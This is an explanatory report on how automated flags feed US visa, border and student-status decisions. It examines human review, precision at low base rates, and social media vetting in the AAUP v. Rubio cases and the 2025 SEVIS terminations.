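# Human review of AI-flagged content in visa and border decisions, and quarterly public reporting on automated screening

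## How automated flags reach visa and border decisions

Governments use software to choose which visa applicants and travellers their officers should examine more closely. The software compares an application or passenger record with other data and marks some people for scrutiny, and this mark is called an automated flag. A flag can lead to an adverse decision, meaning a refusal, revocation, detention or other official act against the person, though in most known systems a human official makes that decision. Officials and critics tend to call the software AI, but much of it only matches database records or applies written rules. The Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has pointed out that sorting travellers by risk does not require advanced technology.

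Lawyers, campaigners and legislators commonly propose two safeguards. The first is human review, under which a person would have to check every flag before it counts against anyone. The main reason is that a flag is a guess based on whatever data the software had, and someone who looks at the whole file can catch a wrong guess before it leads to a visa refusal. The second is public reporting, often quarterly, under which the agency would have to publish how it uses the screening and with what results. The main reason for reporting is that a single file can't show an error rate. Reviewers see one case at a time and applicants see hardly anything, so outsiders need totals to judge whether the screening works.

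### One application, from form to appeal

Mariam Haddad, an invented applicant, is a civil engineer who wants a US visitor visa to see her brother graduate. She fills in the State Department's online form. Her answers also go to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), because her consulate is part of the Visa Security Program run by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In 2022 the program covered 45 consular posts in 29 countries. At DHS, Customs and Border Protection's (CBP's) Automated Targeting System compares 36 data points from her form with the FBI's Terrorist Screening Database and CBP's own enforcement records. *ICE and CBP Should Improve Visa Security Program Screening and Vetting Operations* (2022), an audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General, describes this route.

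If the comparison finds nothing, DHS automatically recommends that the State Department issue the visa, and no analyst vets the application. This happened to 96 percent of the roughly 4.5 million applications the program screened in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. If Mariam's name and birth date resemble those of someone on the watchlist, her application goes to an analyst at CBP's National Targeting Center, as the other 4 percent (179,177 applications) did. The analyst searches more than 40 databases to determine whether Mariam is the person on the list, and is the first person who can clear her. ICE agents at the consulate then read the analyst's result, vet the application further if they see a need, and investigate if a concern remains. They can also clear her. DHS then recommends that the State Department issue or deny the visa.

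An automated flag is only a recommendation. Congress gave consular officers the power to issue or refuse visas, and they generally interview the applicant in person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026). Some grounds for refusal depend on a record, such as criminal convictions, while others depend on a forecast, such as whether a visitor will go home when the visa runs out or is likely to engage in terrorist activity. A flag probably has more influence on the forecasts, because the officer has no court record to check it against.

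The officer may also want more information before deciding. State Department guidance does not let officers simply put a case on hold, so the officer refuses the application and sends it into "administrative processing". Mariam logs in and reads that the government has refused her application, although the case is still open.

If the refusal stands, Mariam can do little except reapply. The State Department has no uniform appeal beyond review by a supervisor and, in some cases, an advisory opinion. Under a doctrine called consular nonreviewability, US courts generally will not hear a challenge from an applicant abroad. They make exceptions only when a statute expressly allows review or a refusal burdens a US citizen's constitutional rights, and even then the government needs only a reason that is legitimate on its face and given in good faith. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in *Department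 of State v. Muñoz*, that a citizen has no fundamental liberty interest in a foreign spouse's admission. The officer will normally cite the statute behind the refusal, but the law firm Fennemore warned clients in *The New Reality of Consular Visa Processing* (2026) that applicants may never learn what concern the screening raised. Because Mariam has no later appeal to correct a hasty first check, the outcome depends almost entirely on the people who handle her file before the decision.

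Screening continues after a visa is issued. CBP officers use the same targeting system at ports of entry, and they can revoke a visa there if they conclude that the traveller no longer qualifies. The State Department can revoke a visa at any time. If Mariam is already in the country when her visa is revoked, ICE may open removal proceedings, in which an immigration judge can intervene. A court can review the revocation itself only if it is the sole ground for removing her.

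Software does not refuse Mariam a visa at any point on this path. As of July 2026, Fennemore's lawyers knew of no public evidence that an autonomous AI system approves or denies US visas. They placed the new tools "upstream" of the decision, where software sorts, compares, summarises and routes information before an officer reads it. These tools can still affect the result. A flag makes a routine file look suspicious and adds weeks or months of delay, which amounts to a refusal when the trip is for a graduation. It also affects how the officer reads the rest of the file, and officers may follow the flag against other evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. Canada has tried to avoid this in its visitor visa system, where officers make every refusal but do not see the sorting rules or the system's analysis of the case, according to *Is This Not Enough?* (2026). European law has gone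 some way towards treating the upstream step as a decision. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

### Three sources of flags

The software flagged Mariam because she nearly matched an existing list entry about a named person. The analyst only has to determine whether she is that person, and further searching can usually settle this. Judging whether the entry should have been on the list is harder, and the analyst may have no way to find out.

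The same system also uses written rules. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) describes rules that look for patterns taken from officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, past cases and raw intelligence. A rule can pick out a traveller whom no agency has ever recorded as a concern. A hypothetical rule might flag everyone who pays cash for a one-way ticket through a particular city. CBP officers review these matches to confirm that they still have an interest in the traveller. The traveller may well have bought such a ticket, so the reviewer has to ask whether the pattern means anything in this person's case, not just whether the match is correct. The department also stated that its rules produce scores for cargo and vehicles but not for travellers, although people often assume that travellers are secretly scored.

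A learned model flags applicants using patterns from past cases rather than a database entry or a hand-written rule. Developers train it on those cases and their outcomes so that it learns which combinations of features went with which outcome, and the agency then runs it on new applicants. Bither and Ziebarth (2021), in *Automating decision-making in migration policy*, warned that a model trained on past visa decisions can reproduce the biases of the officers who made them, and that with some models even the designers cannot tell which variables produced a result. A reviewer who receives only a "high risk" label from such a model cannot check the reasons for it.

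ICE planned to use machine-learning software to predict whether a visa applicant might commit a crime or a terrorist act, but it dropped the plan in 2018, according to the privacy group EPIC's *ICE Abandons "Extreme Vetting" Software to Screen Visa Applicants* (2018). Fifty-four specialists in machine learning and related fields had objected that no computational method could reliably measure the traits ICE was looking for, including being a "positively contributing member of society". Models have improved greatly since then, but that trait is no easier to measure.

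### Three places for the reviewer

A law that calls for "human review" can mean quite different arrangements. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes processes that stop without a human from processes that run by themselves unless a human interrupts them.

A consular officer decides every visa application. Flagged applications first wait for a DHS analyst to check them, while the rest go to the State Department with an automatic recommendation. Every visa decision therefore involves a person, but most DHS recommendations do not, and an official could truthfully cite either fact. A third kind of reviewer monitors how many flags the software raised in the past month, for which nationalities, and how many the analysts set aside. Baum and Laux class this kind of periodic review as correction after the event. It can change how the software treats later applicants but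 doesn't help those already screened.

Under Baum and Laux's definition, a compulsory sign-off is a gate even if the official signs without reading, which is rubber-stamping. Meaningful human review requires a person who has the information, time, skill and authority to reject the flag, and who uses them. The inspector general's audit provides rare evidence of how analysts ordinarily review flags. Auditors drew 120 flagged applications at random and found 13 in which the analysts' notes did not support the conclusion. In some, an analyst had declared a false match without explaining why. Analysts also told the auditors that they did not know the program's written procedure or did not use it. The auditors saw no sign that the 13 decisions were wrong, but later readers cannot check an analyst's conclusion if the file gives no reasons for it.

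All 120 of those applications carried a flag, and checking flagged applications cannot find people whom the software should have flagged but did not. The auditors had also planned to test 385 applications to see whether the system compared all 36 data points, but they dropped the test because CBP kept only the overall result of each screening. There is reason to expect misses, because DHS OIG found in a separate audit, *DHS Needs to Improve Its Screening and Vetting of Asylum Seekers and Noncitizens*, that CBP could not access all the federal data it needed for complete screening. Consular officers do see unflagged applicants, but the screening result is clean, so they have only the interview and the papers to go on.

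The remedy is to send some unflagged cases to reviewers without telling them what the software concluded. Canada did something similar in its early visa pilot, where officers re-examined 10 percent of the automatic approvals blind. The immigration department told Bither and Ziebarth's source that the officers agreed with 99 percent of those approvals.

Monitoring totals is also the only one of the three places for human review where people outside the agency can take part, provided the agency publishes the figures. US practice has not been encouraging. The American Immigration Lawyers Association's *Trump's DOS Doctrine Misses the Mark* (2026) urged Congress to impose reporting requirements on the State Department at a time when the latest available figures on temporary visas were nine months old. Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey have asked Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability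 Office (GAO), to investigate how DHS and the Justice Department use AI to label people as potential threats, according to *Wyden Markey demand answers from Trump administration using AI and other technology*, published by Wyden's office.

### Why most flags for a rare danger are wrong

A reviewer's workload and the share of flags that are correct both depend heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all screened people who actually meet the criterion.

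Ten million people apply for visas in a year, and 1 in 10,000 meets the criterion, which makes 1,000 people. The software finds 90 percent of them, so it raises 900 correct flags and misses 100 people. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,999,000 applicants, which adds 99,990 flags. Reviewers receive 100,890 flags in all. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 900 divided by 100,890, or about 0.9 percent. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-flag rate *f*:

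precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

At 20 minutes a flag, the review takes 33,630 hours. If a full-time reviewer works about 1,700 hours a year, that requires 20 reviewers. The table compares this with the same software at a false-flag rate of 10 percent.

| Invented example: 10 million applicants | 1% false-flag rate | 10% false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong flags | 99,990 | 999,900 |
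| Precision | about 0.9% | about 0.09% |
| Review time at 20 minutes a flag | 33,630 hours | 333,600 hours |
| Full-time reviewers | about 20 | about 200 |
| Correct flags per reviewer per year | about 45 | 4 or 5 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the better version as 99 percent accurate, since it sorts 99 percent of all applicants correctly. Software that never flagged anybody would be 99.99 percent accurate. Improving detection would hardly help, since precision would still be just under 1 percent if the software found all 1,000 people. Precision depends mainly on the false-flag rate, which would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 before even half the flags were right. Precision is also much higher when the target is more common. If 1 applicant in 100 met the criterion, as might be true of some paperwork fault, the original software would reach a precision of about 48 percent.

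The bottom row of the table matters for the quality of review. At the 10 percent rate, a reviewer handles some 5,000 flags a year and meets a real case every two or three months. A reviewer who cleared everything would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time but would miss the rare correct flag. Wrongly upheld flags are more numerous. If reviewers at the 1 percent rate rightly clear 95 percent of the wrong flags, they still uphold about 5,000 flags against people who do not meet the criterion, more than five for every correct flag the software raised. A perfect reviewer would set aside 99.1 percent of the flags. When the target is rare, a low overturn rate (the share of reviewed flags that reviewers set aside) therefore suggests that reviewers are upholding flags without proper scrutiny.

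Real figures are of a similar order, though they don't establish the precision. The Visa Security Program's 4 percent flag rate lies between the two invented cases. Reviewing its 179,177 flags at 20 minutes each would have taken about 12 people three years, and searching 40 databases may well take longer than 20 minutes. For fiscal year 2016, GAO counted over 2.1 million applications screened and over 8,000 recommended refusals, or about 1 in 260. Assuming the flag rate was already 4 percent then, roughly one flag in ten led to a recommended refusal. That is well above the precision in the example, perhaps because the program looks for criminals and other ineligible applicants as well as terrorists. But a recommended refusal doesn't confirm a threat, because the analysts and agents who agreed with the flag may have been wrong.

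## Social media vetting of visa holders and applicants in the United States

In social media vetting, officials search the online posts of visa applicants and visa holders for reasons to refuse or revoke a visa. Checking a watchlist match is mainly a question of fact, but an official who reads a post has to decide what the author meant and whether that meaning justifies refusing or revoking a visa. The result of social media vetting therefore depends much more on the official's judgement and on the rule the official applies.

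Since 2019, visa applicants have had to disclose every social media account they used in the previous five years, according to the digital rights group EFF. In 2025 the Trump administration began to use posts more aggressively, against people already living in the country as well as applicants abroad.

### From "Catch and Revoke" to routine vetting

On 28 February 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable titled "Catch and Revoke" to more than 200 diplomatic posts. Judge Young (2025) summarised it in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, issued after a nine-day trial in *AAUP v. Rubio*. In that lawsuit, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association challenged the arrest of foreign students and academics over pro-Palestinian protest. According to Young, Rubio told consular officers to monitor visa holders through the government's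 law enforcement systems, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. John Armstrong, the State Department's most senior consular official, testified that the cable gave officers no new legal power and only asked them to use their existing power more vigilantly. Officers evidently did so, since the department told its posts in May that revocations had doubled. Young also reports a 150 percent increase compared with the period from 1 March to 15 April 2024.

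On 25 March 2025, another cable from Rubio required officers to screen the social media of visa applicants and existing visa holders. Two weeks later, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that decides applications for green cards and other benefits, announced that it would treat antisemitic activity on social media as a ground for denial. On 18 June, new State Department guidance for student and exchange visas introduced a review of each applicant's whole "online presence". This includes search results, media coverage and other open sources as well as social media, according to the University of Washington's *Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants*. EFF reported that Rubio also ordered officers to refuse student applicants whose posts showed "a hostile attitude toward U.S. citizens or U.S. culture".

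The department then extended the review beyond students, first to skilled workers on H-1B visas, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Dept. of State announces expanded screening*. On 30 March 2026 the department added many smaller groups, listed in the U.S. State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026). They include diplomats' domestic workers, trainees, fiancés of US citizens, religious workers and cultural exchange participants. The department also added the visas for witnesses, informants and victims of crime, some of whom may have good reason to keep their accounts private.

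The State Department next extended the review to journalists. On 6 August 2026, *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (Lewis, 2026) relayed a report of the plan by the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, which cited an internal memo. The department declined to confirm the details, although its official X account shared a link to the article. Six weeks later, it confirmed the plan in an update to its announcement. Since 1 October 2026, the review has covered foreign media representatives, along with Canadian and Mexican professionals under the North American trade agreement and their dependents. The department instructs everyone in these groups to set all their social media profiles to "public" or "open".

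The list does not include ordinary visitor visas, so Mariam's posts would go through this review only if she came to study or work. It also excludes travellers from visa-waiver countries, since they need no visa for a short stay.

### Who claims that AI reads the posts

The claim that AI drives Catch and Revoke comes mainly from one news report, Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students*, which introduced the program to the public in March 2025. The article described an "AI-fueled" effort that included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. Its sources were unnamed senior State Department officials, one of whom argued that it would be negligent to ignore public information about applicants when AI tools were available. The article does not name the product or describe how the software selected posts or who checked the results.

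The only completed search that the officials described was a comparison of records, which would not need AI. They had searched 100,000 people in the government's database of foreign students for anyone whose visa the Biden administration had revoked after an arrest or a suspension from school, and found none. Rubio described something similar in April 2025, when he told an interviewer that most of the student visas then being cancelled involved offences such as drunk driving, which DHS had found by cross-referencing its systems. DHS also used database checks when it terminated foreign students' records that spring.

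Published official statements provide little further information. In its September 2026 announcement, the State Department wrote that it relies on "every available source of information" and did not mention AI. Agencies do buy surveillance software, but a purchase doesn't show that anyone uses the product to read students' posts. For example, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which catalogues changes in US immigration policy, lists a $30 million award to Palantir for an ICE platform called ImmigrationOS.

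The number of accounts reviewed is weaker evidence of AI use than some people assume. If a reviewer spends an hour on each account, 50,000 accounts take 50,000 hours, or about 29 full-time reviewers for a year, which a large agency could manage by hand. But it would be hard to read everything that a million visa holders post every week without some kind of automatic filter.

In *UAW v. Department of State*, filed in New York in October 2025, three unions that represent graduate student workers allege that the government uses automated tools and AI to watch the online expression of every visa holder and noncitizen in the United States, with a particular focus on campuses. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, the unions argue that the program violates the Fifth Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions.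 They want the court to stop the program and bar the government from relying on records it has already collected. As of its August 2026 entries, the tracker still listed the case as in litigation and showed no ruling.

The plaintiffs in *AAUP v. Rubio* had similarly argued that the government used AI to flag speech critical of Israel, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *AAUP v. Rubio* (2025). The trial did not support this claim, at least for the cases it examined. Young's account of how analysts found and investigated protesters describes people going through lists of names and mentions no AI tool. The headings of AAUP's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025), which follow the operation step by step, do not mention AI either. AI may still have been used in the wider review of student visa holders, a different operation from the one the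 court studied most closely. The government also withheld some details of its methods. The public evidence does not show what share of the revocations, if any, began with an automated flag.

### How officials handled five cases

The trial is still the most detailed public evidence of how officials use online material to reach an adverse decision. Officials would follow much the same steps if software had supplied the names.

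In early March 2025, leaders of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative branch of ICE, asked its intelligence office to look into campus protesters. Peter Hatch, who had run the office since 2019, had never received such a request. Someone in the DHS leadership, he could not recall who, told him to review the people named on the website of Canary Mission, an anonymous pro-Israel group that lists more than 5,000 people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Hatch had not known of the site. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, and the rest came from the website of a group called Betar US and from HSI's leadership.

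HSI formed a "Tiger Team" to work through the names quickly. Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case* reports that the team had about ten analysts. They looked for criminal records, immigration violations, press articles and posts, and compiled their findings in a "report of analysis". They normally wrote a report on everyone they investigated, but because there were so many names, they wrote reports only on people who had engaged in protests, who made up less than 5 percent of the 5,000.

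Nobody told the analysts what counted as "supporting terrorist organizations". Hatch testified that an analyst looks for indicators, such as statements in favour of a terrorist leader or donations to an affiliated group, and does not judge whether they amount to support for terrorism. Later officials made that judgement. Andre Watson, who headed HSI's National Security Division, decided which reports to send to the State Department and signed a letter for each. At the State Department, Armstrong could revoke a visa himself. If the person had a green card or the case rested on foreign policy grounds, he made a recommendation to Rubio, who by law had to decide personally.

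Young gives the dates for five people. The decision in the fourth column is Rubio's in every case except Öztürk's, which Armstrong decided.

| Person (status) | Analysts' report | HSI's letter | State Department's decision | Arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yunseo Chung (green card) | 6 March | 6 March | 8 March | None; she obtained a court order first |
| Mahmoud Khalil (green card) | 6 March | 7 March | 8 March | 8 March |
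| Badar Khan Suri (exchange visa) | 10 March | 14 March | 15 March | 17 March |
| Mohsen Mahdawi (green card) | 12 March | 14 March | 15 March | 14 April |
| Rümeysa Öztürk (student visa) | 17 March | 21 March | 21 March | 25 March |

The State Department took no more than two days to decide each case, and it decided Öztürk's on the day the letter arrived. This speed alone doesn't show that the reviews were careless, because the files were short and several officials read each one. But Watson signed all five letters without writing any of them, and for Chung, Khalil and Mahdawi, Armstrong relied solely on what HSI had sent him.

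Khan Suri's case shows how several people can review a file without any of them taking responsibility for the judgement. DHS analysts reported that he was married to the daughter of a senior Hamas figure and that, according to open sources, he spread Hamas propaganda. State Department staff looked for further evidence of antisemitic conduct or intimidation and found none. Armstrong told Rubio this but still recommended action, saying that the department deferred to DHS as the investigating agency. Rubio wrote in his decision that he also deferred to DHS. Yet the DHS analysts were supposed to collect indicators and leave the judgement to others. The accusation that Khan Suri was "actively supporting Hamas terrorism" went through the whole process without anyone at the State Department confirming it.

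Claims could also become more serious as officials passed them on. HSI's letter on Khalil tied him to a protest where people handed out flyers written by Hamas. Young found no evidence that Khalil had handed out any. Four days after the date of the letter, the White House press secretary told reporters that Khalil had distributed the flyers.

Some of the arresting agents made their own checks on whether they had the authority to make the arrests. The agent in charge of Khalil's arrest, who had heard that the Secretary of State or the White House was interested in the case, asked colleagues to confirm that the arrest had a legal basis. In Öztürk's case, a supervising agent who had never seen such an instruction consulted the agency's lawyers. By then, it was no longer up to the agents to decide whether the evidence supported the arrests.

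Outsiders can follow all this because of the trial. The New York Times and other media organisations asked the court to unseal the exhibits, and the judge agreed in January 2026 over the government's opposition, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *AAUP v. Rubio Memorandum and order* (2026). The released papers include the analysts' reports on all five people. In *Trial evidence reveals concerted effort to deport noncitizens for their political speech*, the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises those reports for repeating unverified allegations from Canary Mission. The institute represents the plaintiffs, but Young's description supports the criticism in Öztürk's case, since a Canary Mission page was one of the main attachments to the report on her.

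### Why posts are hard to judge

In 2012 US border officers turned back an Irish traveller because of two tweets. In one he said he was going to "destroy America", which was slang for partying, and in the other he joked about digging up Marilyn Monroe's grave. EFF uses the case to argue that people misread posts even when no software is involved. The case is a single anecdote and gives no error rate, but it shows the kind of mistake to expect, in which officers identify the right person and quote the posts correctly but misunderstand what they mean.

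Suppose Mariam Haddad applies for a student visa and an officer reviews her accounts. She has shared a video of an attack without comment. She may approve of the attack, be horrified by it, or think her friends should see the news. Under another post, about a neighbour killed in an air raid, she has called him a martyr in Arabic. Many Arabic speakers use the word for anyone who dies violently, but an English translation can make it sound like praise for a fighter. A search for her name also turns up an angry account that belongs to somebody else.

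Each of these errors requires a different remedy. For the translation, the reviewer needs someone who knows the language and how people use it. For the shared video, the reviewer needs to read what Mariam posted before and after it, because a single post may be impossible to interpret on its own. For the account under her name, the reviewer needs evidence that it is hers, such as a matching email address or photographs. The easiest check in all three cases is to ask Mariam, which the officer can do at a consular interview, but this helps only if the officer tells her which post caused concern.

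Software can repeat these mistakes on a larger scale. EFF argues that automated tools struggle with nuance, reproduce the biases in their data and encourage automation bias. The first point is weaker now, because language models handle slang, irony and translation much better than the tools of a few years ago. They still can't tell why someone reposted something without comment, or identify who runs an account from a common name alone. A fluent summary may even make the reviewer's job harder, because an officer who reads "applicant has praised martyrs" has less reason to examine the original post than one who gets the post itself with a rough translation.

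### The case for vetting

The government's argument starts with the consequences of failed screening. Armstrong told the court, "If we get this stuff wrong, you get 9/11." He also mentioned the Boston Marathon bombing and a Molotov cocktail attack in Colorado. On this view, a mistaken refusal deprives one person of a trip or a degree, while a missed attacker may kill many people, so an agency could reasonably accept many wrong flags for each correct one. The U.S. State Department makes the same point more generally when it calls every visa decision a national security decision.

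That reasoning works only if reading posts helps to find dangerous people, and there is little public evidence that it does. The Biden administration reviewed the government's use of social media identifiers, the account names that applicants disclose. One document from that review, *Current Use of [redacted] in Screening and Vetting*, appears to come from the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), the agency that pools US intelligence on terrorism. The Knight First Amendment Institute obtained it through a lawsuit. Based on NCTC's screening figures for certain groups of travellers, the document concludes that adding the identifiers had "very little impact".

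The finding deserves some weight because it comes from an agency with access to classified records and no obvious reason to play down a screening tool. But censors blacked out the names of the groups and of the data, so the link to social media is the institute's interpretation, though a plausible one. The review also concerned what identifiers add to NCTC's screening, which is different from having an officer read a student's posts for hostility to the United States. That might find more, or it might find only opinions. In 2018, ICE dropped its plan to predict dangerousness with software.

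Reading posts may also fail to catch attackers because applicants know that officers will look. The department instructs them to make their profiles public, so someone planning an attack can delete the evidence first or disclose only a harmless account. Those who leave controversial posts up are more likely to be people who see nothing wrong with them.

Vetting also takes up staff. HSI drew its Tiger Team partly from its counterterrorism, counterintelligence and cyber units. Young took no position on whether this was a good use of staff. Under the government's own reasoning about the harm of a missed attack, however, the hours those analysts spent on protesters count against the program.

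Rubio has also said repeatedly that a visa is a privilege and that nobody has a right to one, an argument that does not depend on catching terrorists. He argues that if an officer would have refused a visa to a student who announced support for Hamas at the interview, the government should be able to revoke the visa when it discovers that support later. This has some logic, since a fact that justifies refusing a visa can also justify revoking it. He also places the burden of proof on the visa holder.

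The argument that a visa is a privilege leaves open which facts may justify refusing or revoking one. Congress generally forbids officials to exclude or deport people on foreign policy grounds because of beliefs or statements that would be lawful in the United States, unless the Secretary of State personally determines that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. Young went further and held that noncitizens who are lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens. If he is right, the government may have wide discretion over visas but still not be free to revoke one as punishment for a lawful opinion. Officials can also grant or revoke a visa by mistake, so calling it a privilege is no reason to check the evidence less carefully.

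### A careful review of a bad rule

A good reviewer could catch most of the errors above. A more serious objection to human review is that it cannot fix the rule that officials apply. If that rule is vague or unlawful, a careful reviewer may find that the file meets it and confirm the flag.

Öztürk's case tests this objection because analysts read her file carefully. She was a graduate student at Tufts University with no criminal record. HSI's report on her relied on a Canary Mission page and a newspaper article she had co-written, which urged the university to disclose its investments and divest from companies with ties to Israel. The analysts also attached a news story about the suspension of a different student group. HSI's letter connected her to that group because an organisation she belonged to had supported the same proposals.

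Stuart Wilson, a deputy assistant secretary at the State Department, wrote that DHS had supplied no evidence that Öztürk had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported a terrorist organisation. He found nothing linking her to the conduct for which Tufts had suspended the other group, and he noted that the information did not establish that she was ineligible for a visa. Wilson had checked the case carefully, but he still recommended revocation because Armstrong could revoke her visa at his discretion, based on "the totality of the circumstances". Armstrong revoked it the same day.

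Wilson's choice of legal route made this possible. HSI had asked whether Öztürk was deportable on foreign policy grounds, which would have required Rubio's personal decision and triggered the protection for lawful speech. Wilson instead chose ordinary visa revocation, which needed only a consular official's approval and is allowed by a statute that contains no such protection, so the weaker case faced fewer legal requirements. Wilson also recommended a "silent" revocation, which apparently meant that nobody would notify Öztürk.

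Armstrong testified that he had "thought long and hard" about the case, and Young believed him. Armstrong had written "actions, not words" in his notes, and by actions he meant protesting against Tufts' relationship with Israel and associating with certain groups. Young pointed out that the Constitution protects expressive acts of this kind as well as words. He described the government's witnesses as "decent, credible, dedicated non-partisan professionals", but found that their superiors had used them to reach conclusions already decided.

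A clearer rule might well have led the same people to the opposite result. Armstrong had received no guidance on what antisemitism means and relied on what he considered a common understanding. In his view, people who say they oppose only Israel, not Jews, are often dodging. Yet according to the State Department's website, criticism of Israel similar to that levelled at other countries "cannot be regarded as antisemitic". If Armstrong had been bound by that sentence, Wilson's memo would have given him little reason to revoke. An older DHS policy would have stopped the case even sooner. In 2021 Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, instructed ICE that a noncitizen's exercise of free speech rights should never be a factor in an enforcement decision.

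The objection holds for the cases the court examined, but it doesn't make the review worthless. Wilson recorded exactly what evidence was missing, and his memo later helped Young conclude that there was none. Armstrong warned Rubio that DHS had offered no other ground for removing Chung and Khalil and that courts might scrutinise the decisions. A reviewer who can't change the outcome can still leave evidence for someone who can, but only if the reviewer writes down reasons and somebody outside the agency can read them.

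A table of overturn rates would count Öztürk's case as a flag that a human checked and upheld. This would make the screening look more accurate, even though the reviewer found no evidence of what HSI alleged. Outsiders can interpret an upheld flag only if they know what criterion the reviewer applied.

Human review of flagged cases cannot prevent some of the harm, because it falls on people who were never flagged. Government witnesses denied that there was a policy of deporting people for their views. Young accepted that the two secretaries had not set out to deport every pro-Palestinian noncitizen, but found that they had targeted a few to frighten others into silence. Two noncitizen academics changed their plans although neither had been flagged. Megan Hyska, a Canadian philosopher with a green card, testified that she had withheld an opinion piece critical of the administration. Bernhard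 Nickel, a German professor at Harvard, stopped going to protests and cancelled a trip to see his terminally ill brother.

### The difference a court can make

All five people in the table were in the United States, which gave them access to a judge. Chung obtained an order preventing her arrest. Khalil won a preliminary injunction from a judge who found that the foreign policy provision, as Rubio had applied it to him, was probably too vague to be constitutional. Other judges granted bail to Mahdawi and Khan Suri while their cases continued. In Öztürk's case, a judge observed that the only specific act the government had cited was her article. These judges examined the evidence independently, but in most cases only after agents had detained the person.

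The broader challenge has moved more slowly. On 22 January 2026, Young declared the deportation policy unconstitutional, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot* (2026) reported that he declined to issue a broad injunction and planned a narrower remedy for noncitizen members of the academic groups that had sued. Both sides appealed, so a higher court may still overturn the ruling. The AAUP filed its response brief with the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, in August (AAUP, 2026).

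An applicant abroad with a file like Öztürk's would probably get no trial and no unsealed memo, and might have no way to discover that an official had noticed the lack of evidence. Under the doctrine of consular nonreviewability, courts normally do not ask whether the evidence supported a visa refusal. Rubio acknowledged in an April 2025 interview that some people "just don't know" why officers denied their visas.

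Most people who go through the online-presence review apply from abroad. If a consular officer misreads a post, the error can stand indefinitely, whereas a judge in Vermont or New Jersey might question such an error within weeks if the person were already in the United States. The applicant can try again, but the next officer may find both the same post and the earlier refusal.

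## The termination of foreign students' records in 2025

In spring 2025, ICE terminated thousands of foreign students' records in a government database because the students had matched entries in a police database. Nothing in the court papers suggests that ICE used AI for the matching. Most of the matches identified the right person, but officials erred by treating a match as proof that the student had broken the terms of a visa.

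Universities use the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS) to report whether their foreign students are enrolled. An ICE office called the Student and Exchange Visitor Program runs the database. A visa only lets a student travel to the United States and ask to enter. The right to stay comes from a separate legal status, which lasts while the student studies full time or does approved practical training afterwards. A student with an expired visa can therefore be in the country lawfully. SEVIS marks each student's record as active or terminated, and the State Department's manual calls the system the definitive record of student status.

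### From 1.3 million names to 6,400

Most of the known details come from a lawsuit by Akshar Patel, a student. At a hearing on 29 April 2025, Judge Ana Reyes questioned Andre Watson, the official who had signed HSI's letters about the campus protesters. His answers are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025).

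On instructions from DHS leadership, ICE checked just under 1.3 million foreign students against the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a national database of police records. Watson's staff called the effort the "Student Criminal Alien Initiative", but he knew of no document that set it out. In more than four years in his post, he had not seen a search of students on this scale.

Despite its name, the NCIC also includes missing people and people who were arrested but never tried. Watson accepted that officials should not terminate a student's record because of a match alone, and said his staff had reviewed the matches case by case.

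The search produced over 16,000 matches. The staff cut these to 13,900 and then to just over 6,400, partly by checking that the person in the police record was the person in SEVIS. Watson estimated that 10 to 20 federal employees, helped by contractors, did this work in two to three weeks. If the employees worked on nothing else, they had between 800 and 2,400 hours, or three to nine minutes for each of the original matches. That is enough time to read how a criminal case ended, and Watson testified that his staff had sorted the matches by charge and outcome. But the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* concludes that it remains unclear whether this review spared anyone.

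ICE sent the 6,400 names to the State Department in daily spreadsheets. John Armstrong, the consular official who revoked Rümeysa Öztürk's visa, was Watson's main contact there. The department revoked over 3,000 visas and found that the other students' visas had already expired. Watson testified that the department sent all the names back, so it does not seem to have cleared anyone.

Emails from early April show how the two agencies handled one batch:

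- On 1 April at 4:58 p.m., Watson sent the State Department 735 names for review and "any action deemed appropriate".
- On 2 April at 3:35 p.m., a State Department official replied with two lists. For students with valid visas, the official asked how ICE wanted to prioritise the revocations. For students without valid visas, the official asked ICE to terminate their SEVIS records.
- At 3:50 p.m., an ICE division chief ordered staff to terminate everyone.

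Fifteen minutes for 735 people is little more than a second each. The division chief may have assumed that the analysts and the State Department had already done the checking, but the State Department's email doesn't support that assumption. It described a comparison with the department's visa systems and did not mention the criminal charges. The order also went further than the email, which had asked for terminations only for people on the second list. Judge Jeffrey White, who heard a related case in California, later attributed the 15 minutes to the State Department, according to the magazine Reason, but the emails show that the 15 minutes passed at ICE.

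By 10 April, DHS had terminated 4,736 records, according to the Association of American Universities' *Policy Actions Aimed at International Students and Scholars* (2026). A government witness later put the total at about 5,500 between January and early May. In all of 2024, the same office had started about six terminations, typically in emergencies such as a report that a student had guns and was threatening a teacher.

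### Three students and their charges

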